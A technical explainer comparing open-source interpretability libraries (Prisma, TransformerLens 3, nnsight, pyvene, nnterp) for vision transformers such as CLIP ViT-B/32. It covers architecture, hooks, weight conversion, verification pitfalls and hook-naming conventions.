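# Open-source libraries for mechanistic interpretability of vision transformers

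## Vision transformers and the tools for looking inside them

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a text. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out which steps inside a trained network turn its input into its output. To do this for an image model, they need software that records the numbers inside the network as it runs and lets them change those numbers to see what happens. Several open-source libraries do this. The main one for vision is Prisma, which took much of its design from TransformerLens, an older library for language models.

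### One image on its way through CLIP

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer by applying a standard text transformer directly to images with as few changes as possible. Much interpretability work uses a close relative, the image half of OpenAI's CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, which was trained in several sizes. In the name ViT-B/32, "B" stands for the base size and "32" for the side of a patch in pixels.

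The model splits a 224×224-pixel colour image into a 7×7 grid of 49 patches, each 32×32 pixels. In general, an image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$. With three colour channels, each patch here holds 3,072 numbers, which a learned linear projection turns into a vector of 768 numbers called a patch token. In code this step is usually a Conv2D layer, the standard sliding-filter operation of image networks, with filters 32 pixels wide that move 32 pixels at a time. The filter positions never overlap, so the result is the same as flattening each patch and multiplying it by one matrix.

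The model then puts one more vector in front of the 49. This class token (often written CLS) corresponds to no part of the image: its starting value is a learned constant, identical for every input. The sequence now has 50 positions. To each position the model adds a learned position embedding, because nothing else in the architecture marks where a patch came from. If $x^i$ is the flattened patch $i$, $E$ the projection matrix and $e_i$ the position embedding, the sequence starts as

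$$z_0^{0} = x_{\text{class}} + e_0, \qquad z_0^{i} = x^{i}E + e_i \quad (i = 1,\dots,49).$$

The position embeddings are a numbered list with no built-in rows or columns. Patch 8 lies directly below patch 1, but the model starts training without that information. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that it has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch.

CLIP next applies a layer normalization (LN), which rescales each vector to a standard size. The original ViT has no such step at this point. Then come twelve identical blocks, each with two layers:

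$$z'_\ell = \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

The attention layer moves information between positions. It has twelve heads, and each head computes a 50×50 table of weights that determine how much information each position receives from every other. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768.

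The "+" in both equations means that each layer adds its output to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the twelfth block, the vector at any position equals its starting value plus 24 layer outputs, so it makes sense to ask how much a particular layer or head contributed to the answer.

At the end, the model uses only the class token. It normalizes that vector and projects it from 768 numbers to 512, and these 512 numbers are CLIP's description of the image. The 49 patch tokens affect the result only through what the class token collects from them in the attention layers, so changing a patch token after the last attention layer has no effect on the output.

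Other versions differ mainly in size. ViT-B/16 has the same number of blocks and the same vector length as ViT-B/32, but its patches are half as wide, so it splits each image into 196 of them. ViT-L/14 has 256 patches, 24 blocks and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

### What differs from a language model

CLIP also contains a text transformer, which is convenient to compare with its vision transformer. The table uses the dimensions Radford and colleagues report for ViT-B/32. The text length and vocabulary come from *CLIP*, Hugging Face's documentation of the most widely used implementation.

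| | Image encoder | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 12 | 12 |
| Width of each token | 768 | 512 |
| Attention heads per block | 12 | 8 |
| Positions | 50 | up to 77 |
| Input vocabulary | none | 49,408 entries |
| Attention | every position to every position | each position to itself and earlier ones |
| Output comes from | class token, at the start | end-of-text token, at the end |

A text model looks up each token in a fixed table, so a researcher can always identify the exact input at any position. Image patches can't be identified this way because there is no list of all possible patches, and even two patches of grass almost never have the same 3,072 pixel values. The outputs also differ. A generative language model such as GPT-2 (but not CLIP's text encoder) produces a score for every vocabulary entry at every position, while a ViT trained as a classifier produces one set of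 scores for the whole image, over a fixed list of classes.

Whether attention runs in one direction or both affects what an experiment can show. In GPT-2, a change at one position can affect only that position and later ones, so a researcher can often follow information from left to right through a sentence. In a ViT, a change to any patch can reach all 50 positions in the next attention layer.

The remaining difference is training, which also varies among vision transformers. GPT-type language models learn to predict the next token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their ViT on labelled images, and their largest dataset had 303 million images in 18,000 classes. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of an image and its caption. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs, and the loss is lower when matching images and captions have similar vectors and mismatched ones from the same batch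 have dissimilar vectors. The DINO family of models uses self-distillation, which needs neither labels nor captions. A "student" network receives one crop of an image and learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network on another crop. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's past weights.

How a vision transformer was trained determines how easy its output is to interpret. A classifier's scores come with class names. CLIP's 512 numbers mean little alone, but a researcher can compare them with the vector for any caption, such as "a photo of a cat". DINO's output has no words attached, so interpreting it takes an extra step, such as training a small classifier on that output.

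### Hooks, and why researchers wanted something better

Nearly all of these models run in PyTorch, a framework that builds a network out of modules. A module is an object that holds some weights and a forward function, and modules can contain other modules. A forward hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a module and that PyTorch then calls each time the module has finished its computation. The hook receives the module, its inputs and its output. If it returns nothing, the run continues unchanged; if it returns a tensor (an array of numbers), that tensor replaces the output for the rest of the run. According to PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), hooks also work on modules that somebody else wrote, so a researcher can intervene in a downloaded model without editing its code. The following hook sets the class token's share of one MLP output to zero:

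```python
def zero_class_token(module, inputs, output):
    changed = output.clone()
    changed[:, 0] = 0
    return changed

handle = block.mlp.register_forward_hook(zero_class_token)
model(image)
handle.remove()
```

A hook works well for a single measurement, but some purposes don't require one. The ViT class in Hugging Face's Transformers library can return the residual stream after every block and the attention weights of every head on request, as Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (ViT)* describes. This option cannot change the model's activations, and it leaves out quantities such as the output of an individual head.

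Hooks become hard to manage in experiments that touch many layers. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of the 144 attention heads in ViT-B/32 matter for telling cats from dogs, and plans to switch them off one at a time. That takes 144 runs, each with its own hook, and the researcher has to remove every hook before the next run because PyTorch does not do so automatically. The TransformerLens reference page *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* describes a familiar mistake in which someone writes a faulty hook, adds a corrected version, and gets strange results because the faulty one is still active.

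A second difficulty is that hooks can only access a module's inputs and outputs, and many interesting quantities are computed and used inside a single module. For example, hooks can't reach the 50×50 tables of attention weights if the attention layer computes them partway through its forward function. Implementations also differ in their names and the order of dimensions. Hugging Face returns activations as image, then position, then width. The CLIP code in MMSelfSup, a toolkit for self-supervised learning, swaps the first two dimensions before the blocks run. With that order, the hook above would erase the first image in the batch at every position and leave the other images' class tokens unchanged, and PyTorch would raise no error.

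Language model researchers had tools for most of this by 2022. Neel Nanda had been on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which had a good internal tool named Garcon. After leaving, Nanda found that for language models, open-source software offered "very little to dig into their internals", and wrote TransformerLens to fill the gap.

The library inserts modules throughout the model that pass their input along unchanged, giving hooks a place to attach. Each of these hook points has a fixed name. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream after block 5 (counting from 0). TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes one command that runs the model and returns its output with a cache, a dictionary that maps hook names to the recorded tensors, and another that runs the model with a set of interventions and removes them afterwards. The hook names are the same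 for every supported model, so a researcher can often move an analysis from one language model to another by changing a single line.

To provide this convenience, the original TransformerLens ran models through its own implementation of a transformer instead of their published code, so its developers had to adapt every new architecture to fit. They did this for language models in the style of GPT-2, so people working with ViTs could not use the library, though they could borrow the idea.

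### Patching, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

Much of the research done with these libraries relies on a few techniques. One of them, activation patching, tests whether a particular activation carries the information that decides the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on an image of a cat and stores the activations, then runs it on an image of a dog and replaces a single activation with the stored one from the same place. If the score for "cat" rises sharply, that activation carries some of the information that separates the two answers.

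The logit lens applies the model's final output layer directly to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This gives a rough estimate of what the model would predict if it stopped there. In a ViT, one can do the same with patch tokens, though training did not require the output layer to produce meaningful predictions from them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a sum of only a few of them. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that a single direction will instead correspond to something a person can recognise, such as fur or printed text.

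### From 2023 to 2026

Sonia Joseph's *ViT Prisma* (2023), an interpretability library for vision models, appeared soon after TransformerLens. It began as a GitHub repository of deliberately simple code for training small ViTs and looking at their attention heads. The notes for release 0.1.0, reproduced in *Vit-prisma* by the software-security company Safety, describe it as a snapshot before a major rebuild. The next version was to be a vision counterpart of TransformerLens's central model class, with full management of hooks and a cache.

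Joseph presented the rebuilt library to the interpretability community in 2024, in collaboration with Nanda. Its HookedViT class gave image models named hook points like those language models already had, and the first demonstrations included activation patching and a logit lens for individual patches. The Prisma paper followed in April 2025, and a large part of it covers sparse autoencoders for vision models.

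In 2026, tools built for language models began to support images. TransformerLens 3.0, released on April 17, introduced TransformerBridge, which wraps the original Hugging Face model so that the library no longer has to reimplement it (Larson, 2026). The release covered 48 architectures, including LLaVA, a vision-language model (VLM) that takes images and text and answers in text. In July, *Spectra* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presented a library made specifically for VLMs, with support for LLaVA 1.5, SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL.

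## Three ways to attach hooks to a pretrained vision model

Prisma, TransformerLens 3 and nnsight all let researchers read and change a vision transformer's activations, but they run different model code. Prisma has its own implementation of the network and loads the published weights into it. TransformerLens 3 keeps Hugging Face's implementation and wraps it in a layer of standard names. With nnsight, researchers work with whatever PyTorch model they already have and write edits using its own module names. The choice affects how far results can drift from the original model's and how much work it takes to add a new model or reuse an analysis on one.

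### Prisma: a new network with old weights

HookedViT, Prisma's model class, loads pretrained weights from timm (a large PyTorch collection of image models), OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP with many retrained versions) and Hugging Face. Prisma supports more than 75 image and video models from these sources.

Each source names the same parts differently, so conversion starts with renaming them. These are the names for block 6, counting from 0, and for the layers before and after the blocks. The Hugging Face names come from its ViT classifier in version 4 of the Transformers library.

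| Part | timm | OpenCLIP | Hugging Face ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch convolution | `patch_embed.proj` | `visual.conv1` | `vit.embeddings.patch_embeddings.projection` |
| Block 6 | `blocks.6` | `visual.transformer.resblocks.6` | `vit.encoder.layer.6` |
| First layer norm in the block | `norm1` | `ln_1` | `layernorm_before` |
| Queries, keys, values | `attn.qkv` (one matrix) | `attn.in_proj_weight` (one matrix) | `attention.attention.query`, `.key`, `.value` |
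| Attention output | `attn.proj` | `attn.out_proj` | `attention.output.dense` |
| MLP, first and second layer | `mlp.fc1`, `mlp.fc2` | `mlp.c_fc`, `mlp.c_proj` | `intermediate.dense`, `output.dense` |
| Output head | `head` | `visual.proj` | `classifier` |

A converter can copy the patch convolution's weights directly because all three libraries store them in an array of the same shape, which is 768×3×32×32 for a model with 32-pixel patches and vectors of 768 numbers. CLIP's convolution has no bias, so the converter has to fill in zeros if the new network's convolution has one.

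Attention takes more work. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, and the values carry the information that moves between positions. timm computes all three with a single fused matrix of 2,304 rows and 768 columns. The first 768 rows produce the queries, the next 768 the keys and the last 768 the values. Within each group, each of the twelve heads uses 64 consecutive rows.

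To study heads separately, a researcher wants one small matrix per head. If $W$ is the fused matrix and $P$ the 768×768 attention output matrix, the matrices for head $h$ (counting from 0) are

$$W_Q^h = W[64h : 64h{+}64,\ :]^\top, \qquad W_K^h = W[768{+}64h : 768{+}64h{+}64,\ :]^\top,$$

$$W_V^h = W[1536{+}64h : 1536{+}64h{+}64,\ :]^\top, \qquad W_O^h = P[:,\ 64h : 64h{+}64]^\top.$$

With $A^h$ for the head's table of attention weights and $X$ for the normalized input, the layer's output is then

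$$\text{Attention}(X) = \sum_{h=0}^{11} A^h\,(X W_V^h + b_V^h)\,W_O^h + b_O.$$

The split leaves the result unchanged, but each term of the sum is now one head's contribution to the residual stream, which the fused code never computes separately. This layout comes from TransformerLens. Its *Architecture Adapter Specification* lists this rearrangement as a standard rule for models with separate query, key and value matrices.

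Mistakes here are easy to miss, because a wrong split often produces arrays of the right shape. For example, according to TransformerLens' reference page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, the fused matrix in the language model CodeGen consists of four partitions, each of which holds queries, then values, then keys. A converter that assumed the usual order would raise no error, but the converted model would compute nonsense. Transposing the attention output matrix $P$ by mistake is also easy to miss, because $P$ is square and its transpose has the same shape.

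The converter has to copy each layer norm's scale and shift, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The constant is not among the weights, so the converter has to take it from the model's configuration or code. It is $10^{-6}$ in timm's standard ViTs, $10^{-5}$ in OpenAI's CLIP and $10^{-12}$ by default in Hugging Face's ViT.

The output head varies most. A timm classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes ends in a 1,000×768 matrix with a bias, CLIP ends in a projection to 512 numbers with no bias, and a plain DINO encoder has no head. Hugging Face's script for moving timm ViTs into its library has to handle the same differences, so it splits the fused query-key-value matrix into three and includes a function that deletes the classification head.

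### Models that don't fit the template

A single implementation can only support models that perform the same computation, and vision transformers differ in ways that aren't always apparent from their weights alone.

CLIP has an extra layer norm before the first block, so HookedViT needs an option that turns this step on for CLIP and off for an ordinary ViT. If a converter ignored the layer norm, the weights of all twelve blocks would still load correctly, but block 0 would receive vectors of the wrong scale. OpenAI's CLIP models also use a slightly different MLP activation function, $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$, where most ViTs use the exact GELU. Neither function has weights, so the weight file doesn't show which one is correct.

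DINOv2, Meta's second DINO model, uses layer scaling. It multiplies the output of each attention and MLP layer by a learned vector $\lambda$, one number per dimension, before adding it to the residual stream:

$$z' = \lambda_1 \odot \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)) + z.$$

The new implementation can include the multiplication as a separate step, or the converter can fold it into the weights. Since $\lambda$ multiplies each output dimension separately, replacing $W_O^h$ with $W_O^h\,\text{diag}(\lambda_1)$ and $b_O$ with $\lambda_1 \odot b_O$ gives the same residual stream. After folding, however, a hook on the attention output records the scaled vector rather than the unscaled one. Anyone comparing attention outputs between two libraries therefore needs to know which vector each library records.

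The first step is different in video models such as ViViT, which cuts a clip into "tubelets", blocks that span both time and space. By default, the input has 32 frames and each tubelet covers 2 frames and 16×16 pixels, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The patch convolution is therefore three-dimensional, and each filter has 3×2×16×16 = 1,536 weights. A 32-frame clip at 224×224 pixels gives 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 tubelets, or 3,137 positions with the class token.

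A video model can use the same blocks as an image model, but it produces far more data. In ViViT, each head's attention table has about 9.8 million entries per clip, compared with 2,500 per image in ViT-B/32. ViViT's default size has 144 heads, so storing every table for one clip in 32-bit precision takes about 5.7 GB.

Meta's V-JEPA models, which learn from unlabelled video, have no class token or classifier. Each comes with a second network, the predictor, which estimates the representations of hidden parts of a clip.

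Prisma's developers keep these differences in a registry. In *Model Adapting Overhaul*, a GitHub issue about reorganizing the loading code, Joseph describes two files. One loads a model's configuration and weights, and the other holds manual corrections for published configurations that omit information, such as the number of attention heads or whether to normalize the output. The number of heads matters for a conversion because a matrix of 768 rows splits equally well into 12 heads of 64 or 16 heads of 48. Normalization matters for CLIP because it determines whether the 512 output numbers are scaled to length 1.

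### Checking the copy

The obvious test is to give the original model and the copy the same image and compare the outputs. Prisma automates this test, and in the issue Joseph asks volunteers to run it on every model they convert. At the time, most of the models had been adapted, but some were failing the comparison and the V-JEPA family had not yet been converted. Hugging Face's script does a similar check on a photograph of two cats.

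Matching outputs on several images are strong evidence that the conversion is right, because nearly every error described above would change the output. But if a converter swaps heads 3 and 7 consistently in all four matrices, the sum over heads stays the same, so the copy passes even though a paper's "head 3" is now head 7. Comparing final outputs also can't detect a mislabeled hook. To catch these errors, a developer would have to compare intermediate activations as well, and the original code offers no convenient way to get reference values for most of them.

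Even mathematically equivalent implementations of attention add numbers in different orders, so their floating-point results differ slightly. Developers therefore have to choose a tolerance for the comparison, and a real error smaller than that tolerance can go unnoticed.

### TransformerLens 3: a wrapper around the original

TransformerLens used to work the same way as Prisma, but its developers eventually abandoned that approach. Larson, the primary maintainer, called adding new models the "single biggest pain point" of versions 1 and 2. Any difference from Hugging Face's version of a model could also become a bug. When version 2.0 was released, the library supported roughly two dozen model families, and requests for more kept accumulating.

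In version 3, an architecture adapter, a Python class written once per model family, maps the Hugging Face modules to standard names. TransformerLens' specification lists what it has to contain:

1. Configuration values, such as the type of layer norm and of position embedding.
2. A component mapping, which links each standard name to a path in the Hugging Face model. For GPT-2, `blocks` points to `transformer.h` and `unembed`, the output layer, to `lm_head`.
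3. Rules for reshaping weights, such as the division into heads described above.

TransformerLens wraps each mapped module in a "bridge" component, which passes the module's input through one hook and its output through another. Existing analysis code needs few changes. In the migration guide, the loading call becomes `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers`, while `run_with_hooks` and `run_with_cache` stay the same. Researchers can also pass in a Hugging Face model they have already loaded, such as one they have fine-tuned.

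At launch, the project supported 48 architectures, covering 9,000 models. By September, its README, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, listed more than 140 architecture families and 15,000 models.

Larson's release notes describe a verification suite that compares every adapter with the underlying Hugging Face model. Its main phases check whether the outputs match the original (phase 1), whether hooks and caches work (phases 2 and 3), and whether the model generates good text (phase 4). The suite can also compare against an old implementation where a suitable one exists. The results go into a public table of models. Phase 4 doesn't apply to image classifiers, so their verification depends on the first three phases.

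### Weight folding is now optional

Before version 3, TransformerLens changed a model's weights when loading it. The changes made the internals easier to analyse and left the output the same, or the same up to a constant. Version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. This default is safer for vision models.

The first is layer norm folding. A layer norm rescales its input to $\hat{x}$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. The next layer multiplies the result by a matrix, so the two steps combine into one:

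$$(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta)\,W + b \;=\; \hat{x}\,\big(\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big) + \big(\beta W + b\big).$$

A second change subtracts the mean from everything that a layer writes to the residual stream. This is harmless if every later layer reads the stream through a layer norm, as in a standard ViT, because the layer norm removes the mean anyway. But the developers found that ModernBERT's decoder version has no layer norm before its first attention layer, so they had to switch off both folding and centering for it.

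The third change centers the output layer by subtracting the average score from every score. This doesn't affect a classifier's probabilities, because the softmax function that computes them depends only on the differences between scores. It would be wrong for CLIP, however, because researchers compare CLIP's output with caption vectors by the angle between them. Subtracting the average from every coordinate changes that angle and can change which caption fits best.

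The last moves the value bias $b_V$ into the output bias. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so the bias always contributes the same vector, $b_V W_O$. This stops being true once a researcher edits the attention weights, for example by setting a token's attention to a patch to zero without rescaling the other weights. The row then adds up to less than 1, so the original model's bias contribution shrinks while the folded model's stays the same. As a result, the two models give different outputs under the edit, even though their outputs match on every image without it.

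Folding has also caused bugs. According to the project's commit notes from summer 2026, compatibility mode crashed for the GLM language models and silently misarranged a bias in StarCoder2, which shifted log-probabilities by 0.03. The verification runs missed both bugs because the only tests that switch on compatibility mode require the old implementation as a reference, and the developers ran the suite without it. For another model, VaultGemma, compatibility mode shifted outputs by 9.6 even with every folding step disabled, and the developers excluded it from that phase. Researchers who leave compatibility mode off avoid these problems, and their activations match those that other people record from the same Hugging Face model. This is important for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to be used on the kind of activations they were trained on.

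### Does TransformerLens support plain vision transformers?

At launch, the package had no adapter for ViT, CLIP or DINO on its own. Its list of adapters from May 2026 includes LLaVA, a multimodal version of Gemma 3 and HuBERT, an audio model. The adapter specification has components for the image encoders of CLIP and the related model SigLIP, but it labels them "multimodal" and describes using them only as part of a model that also processes text.

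This appears to have changed over the summer. TransformerLens' commit history includes an entry from about August 2026 titled "ViT and AST model verification". (AST, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, applies a ViT to pictures of sound.) According to the entry, the developers verified "a few models" and improved their tests for ViTs. This would almost certainly require some kind of adapter, so basic support probably exists. But the entry includes no model names or scores, and the September README still describes a library for language models in the style of GPT-2. The README lists `supported_models.json` as the complete list of supported models, which is worth checking before planning a project around the bridge.

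The bridge often computes attention with its own code so that hooks can reach the intermediate values. According to the commit notes, this code assumes that each token attends only to earlier ones. Dream, a text model, has attention in both directions, so the developers left the calculation to Hugging Face's module and put hooks on the projections around it. A ViT also attends in both directions, so its adapter needs either the same approach or its own attention code.

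When the test suite checks components one at a time, it skips the image encoders of multimodal models because its test inputs are shaped like text. A perfect component score for LLaVA therefore doesn't cover its ViT.

### nnsight: edits against the model's own names

nnsight dispenses with standard names. In version 0.8.4, from November 2026, a researcher wraps a model and opens a `trace` block, in which they write ordinary Python about values inside the network. nnsight's project page says that it works with any PyTorch model, and demonstrates this on a network of just two linear layers. A ViT from timm, a CLIP model from OpenCLIP and a model that a student wrote last week are all equally acceptable.

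The code in the block and the model take turns running. If the code requests the output of transformer block 6, nnsight runs the forward pass until that block has finished, then gives the code the actual tensor to read or overwrite. The model then continues with the resulting value. The code must therefore request values in the order the model computes them. It can't read block 6 and then block 3, because block 3 has already run. nnsight discards values at the end unless the researcher marks them with `.save()`.

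The same mechanism can compute gradients with respect to an internal value and run several inputs in one pass with separate edits for each. It can also apply modules out of order, which is all a logit lens requires. Researchers can send a trace to NDIF, a remote service that hosts large models, though this matters less for most ViTs, which fit on a single graphics card.

pyvene, a library from Stanford, works on existing PyTorch models too, but the user describes the edit as data instead of writing it as a sequence of commands. A configuration names a component and the kind of intervention, and pyvene builds the hooks from it. This suits experiments that repeat one operation at many places, and makes an intervention easy to save and share. It is also a natural format for interventions with parameters of their own, which a researcher trains. Unusual edits are more awkward, since each has to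 become an intervention class before a configuration can refer to it.

Because nnsight keeps each model's own module names, an analysis written for one architecture breaks on another. Dumas's *nnterp*, a package built on nnsight, renames modules to a common scheme and runs quick checks when it loads a model. The model still runs on the original Hugging Face code.

In practice, nnterp is for language models, although Dumas describes it as an interface for all transformers. According to the project page, users should check that a model loads with `AutoModelForCausalLM` before they report a bug. This is Hugging Face's class for text generators, and it doesn't load image classifiers. The built-in tools are also designed for text. The logit lens returns probabilities over a vocabulary, and a built-in property gives the probabilities of the next token. Neither the page nor its list of planned features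 includes an equivalent for vision. Someone who wants standard names for ViTs with nnsight has to define them.

### One edit in each library

Take a simple edit: setting the output of block 6 to zero. In Prisma, with a loaded HookedViT:

```python
def zero(activation, hook):
    return torch.zeros_like(activation)

logits = hooked_vit.run_with_hooks(
    images, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_resid_post", zero)]
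)
```

With TransformerBridge, the same function works, and the call is nearly identical:

```python
logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    images, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_out", zero)]
)
```

This assumes an adapter for the ViT that accepts images as its main input. `hook_out` is the new-style name, and the older one still works as an alias.

In nnsight, with a ViT from timm:

```python
from nnsight import NNsight

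model = NNsight(timm_vit)
with model.trace(images):
    model.blocks[6].output[:] = 0
    logits = model.output.save()
```

The path `blocks[6]` follows timm's naming. Hugging Face's ViT would need `vit.encoder.layer[6]`, and its blocks also contain a submodule named `output`, which clashes with the name nnsight uses for a module's result. In pyvene, the user would write a configuration with the block's path and a vector of zeros as the replacement.

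The output of a block is the whole residual stream, so setting it to zero at every position erases all information about the image. The model must then give the same scores for every image, which makes this edit a useful test of a new setup. If two very different images get different scores, the edit did not fully take effect.

One likely cause is that some PyTorch modules return a tensor, while others return a tuple with the tensor as its first element. According to nnsight's page, users should write `.output[0]` for modules that return a tuple. If a researcher does that with a module that returns a plain tensor, `[0]` selects the first image in the batch. The code then edits only that image without raising an error, and the mistake has no visible effect when the batch contains a single image.

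To remove only what block 6 adds to the residual stream, the researcher sets the block's attention output and MLP output to zero. Prisma has a hook for each (`blocks.6.hook_attn_out` and `blocks.6.hook_mlp_out`). In nnsight, the researcher writes one line for `model.blocks[6].attn.output` and one for `model.blocks[6].mlp.output`, in that order.

### How faithful each library is to the original

nnsight has the simplest case here, because the model's own code does all the computing. With no edits in the trace, there is no second implementation that could differ.

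Prisma has the most room for error because it reimplements every operation. It guards against mistakes by comparing the reimplementation with the original model. There is little reason for concern about a popular model that passes this check, but for a newly converted model, it is worth rerunning the comparison on images from the actual experiment.

TransformerBridge falls between the other two approaches. Although it is a wrapper, it partly reimplements attention, which brings it closer to Prisma and has led to bugs. When the developers added Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, they found that the bridge's attention applied position information in the wrong pattern, which changed output scores by up to 13.6. The wrappers had also been permanently in training mode, so any model with nonzero dropout randomly discarded some attention weights during analysis and gave different results on identical runs. The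 developers found and fixed both bugs, and in many entries since then the bridge's output matches Hugging Face's exactly. The verification suite is effective and necessary, and an architecture it has not covered deserves as much suspicion as a new conversion.

### Getting inside attention

Many questions about ViTs concern the attention weights themselves, and the three methods rank differently for these. By default, modern PyTorch models compute attention in a single fused operation that returns only the result. A hook can't record the full table of weights because the operation never produces it as a tensor.

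Prisma reimplements the vision transformer as HookedViT, whose attention layer computes each stage separately, with a hook point for each. A researcher can therefore read or replace one head's attention weights as easily as a block's output.

TransformerBridge gets the attention weights by switching the Hugging Face model to "eager" attention, which is slower but computes the table of weights explicitly. Eager and fused attention are mathematically equivalent, but their results have small numerical differences. When an adapter leaves attention to the original module, hooks on the projections can still change the queries, keys and values. Replacing the table is harder because it exists only as an intermediate value inside Hugging Face's function.

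nnsight has a feature for this situation. Its `.source` attribute gives access to individual operations inside a module's forward function, so a researcher can intervene between two lines of somebody else's code. It can't split a fused operation, though. The researcher first has to switch the model to an explicit version, which both timm and Hugging Face offer as a setting. After that, the table for a ViT is available, under whatever name and position it happens to have in that model's code. nnterp's wish list still includes easier access to queries, keys and values.

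### Adding a model, and moving code to it

nnsight requires no additions to the model. A researcher wraps the model, prints it to see the module names, and starts work. However, each analysis then depends on those names. Code moves easily between timm ViTs of different sizes, but moving it from timm to CLIP requires rewriting every module path and checking whether outputs are tensors or tuples and which dimension comes first.

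To add a model to Prisma, a contributor must convert its weights, supply any missing configuration values and get a test to pass. If the model contains an operation that HookedViT lacks, the contributor must also extend the shared implementation without breaking the other models. Every existing HookedViT analysis then runs on the new model.

TransformerBridge reduces the work to one adapter. The developers' funding application on Manifund, *transformerlens bridge funding*, proposed that people could load any PyTorch module "by configuring one file". The finished system comes reasonably close to that for models that resemble existing ones. The number of model families grew from 48 to more than 140 within five months, much of it through AI-written adapters, which shows how little work an adapter now takes. Users don't have to wait for the maintainers to add one, because TransformerLens' *External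 Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how to register an adapter from a separate package without modifying the library.

That route restricts vision models more than language models. The registered name has to match the architecture name in the model's Hugging Face configuration, so the bridge is easiest to use with models that Hugging Face implements, but many image models come from timm. In *Load Timm ViT model weights to huggingface ViT implementation*, anjali-chadha asked how to transfer one. A respondent pointed to Hugging Face's conversion script but warned that some timm variants have no Hugging Face equivalent and would need additional code. For those models, a researcher would have to do a Prisma-style conversion before writing the adapter.

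Prisma is currently the most practical choice for studying attention heads in a standard ViT or CLIP model, because it already provides the model conversion and the hooks inside attention. nnsight is better for a new or unusual architecture, or when exact agreement with the published model matters more than reusable code. TransformerBridge could eventually combine much of what both offer, but its support for image-only models is too recent and thinly documented to rely on without checking the particular model.

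## Hook names and the positions of class and patch tokens

To examine what a model has stored about a cat's ear after block 6, a researcher needs a hook name, which selects a tensor, and a position in that tensor, which selects the patch showing the ear. A misspelled hook name usually raises an error, but a wrong position usually doesn't, because every position holds a vector of the same length.

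### How the names work

Prisma uses the naming scheme from TransformerLens. Each name is the dot-separated path through the model's nested modules to a hook point. In `blocks.6.attn.hook_pattern`, `blocks.6` is the seventh block (counting starts at 0), `attn` is its attention layer and `hook_pattern` is the hook point that the attention weights pass through. `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` has no middle step because the residual stream belongs to the block as a whole.

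Each block has three hooks on the residual stream: `hook_resid_pre` before attention, `hook_resid_mid` between attention and the MLP, and `hook_resid_post` after the MLP. Block 5's `hook_resid_post` and block 6's `hook_resid_pre` therefore hold the same values.

Layer numbering differs in other software. Hugging Face's list of hidden states begins with the input to the first block, so `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` corresponds to index 7. The documentation of saev, a Python package for training sparse autoencoders on ViTs, uses layer −2 in its examples, meaning the second-to-last layer, which is block 10 in a twelve-block model.

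These are the main hook points of block 6 in CLIP ViT-B/32, for a batch of $n$ images. Each full name starts with `blocks.6.`. The TransformerLens 3 column assumes an adapter that uses the library's standard component names.

| Tensor | Prisma | TransformerLens 3 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the block | `hook_resid_pre` | `hook_in` | n × 50 × 768 |
| Output of the first layer norm | `ln1.hook_normalized` | `ln1.hook_out` | n × 50 × 768 |
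| Queries (keys and values have `k` and `v`) | `attn.hook_q` | `attn.q.hook_out` | n × 50 × 12 × 64 |
| Attention scores before the softmax | `attn.hook_attn_scores` | `attn.hook_attn_scores` | n × 12 × 50 × 50 |
| Attention weights | `attn.hook_pattern` | `attn.hook_pattern` | n × 12 × 50 × 50 |
| Head outputs before the output matrix | `attn.hook_z` | `attn.o.hook_in` | n × 50 × 12 × 64 |
| Attention output | `hook_attn_out` | `attn.hook_out` | n × 50 × 768 |
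| Residual stream between the layers | `hook_resid_mid` | `ln2.hook_in` | n × 50 × 768 |
| MLP before its nonlinear function | `mlp.hook_pre` | `mlp.hook_pre` | n × 50 × 3,072 |
| MLP after its nonlinear function | `mlp.hook_post` | `mlp.out.hook_in` | n × 50 × 3,072 |
| MLP output | `hook_mlp_out` | `mlp.hook_out` | n × 50 × 768 |
| Residual stream leaving the block | `hook_resid_post` | `hook_out` | n × 50 × 768 |

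The position dimension comes second in most of these tensors, but the attention tables have two position dimensions. The first indexes the position that receives information, and the second indexes the position that supplies it. To see which patches head 4 draws on when it updates the class token, a researcher takes `pattern[0, 4, 0, 1:]` and reshapes the 49 numbers into a 7×7 map. The slice `pattern[0, 4, 1:, 0]` gives an equally plausible-looking 7×7 map, but it shows how much each patch draws on the class token.

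Researchers using TransformerLens 3 need to check tensor shapes before indexing by head, because its *TransformerBridge Model Structure* page gives two shapes for the queries, one with a separate head dimension and one without. If the heads are joined in a single dimension of 768, `[:, :, 4]` selects one number per position instead of the 64 numbers of head 4. The page also omits the batch dimension from the shape of the attention weights.

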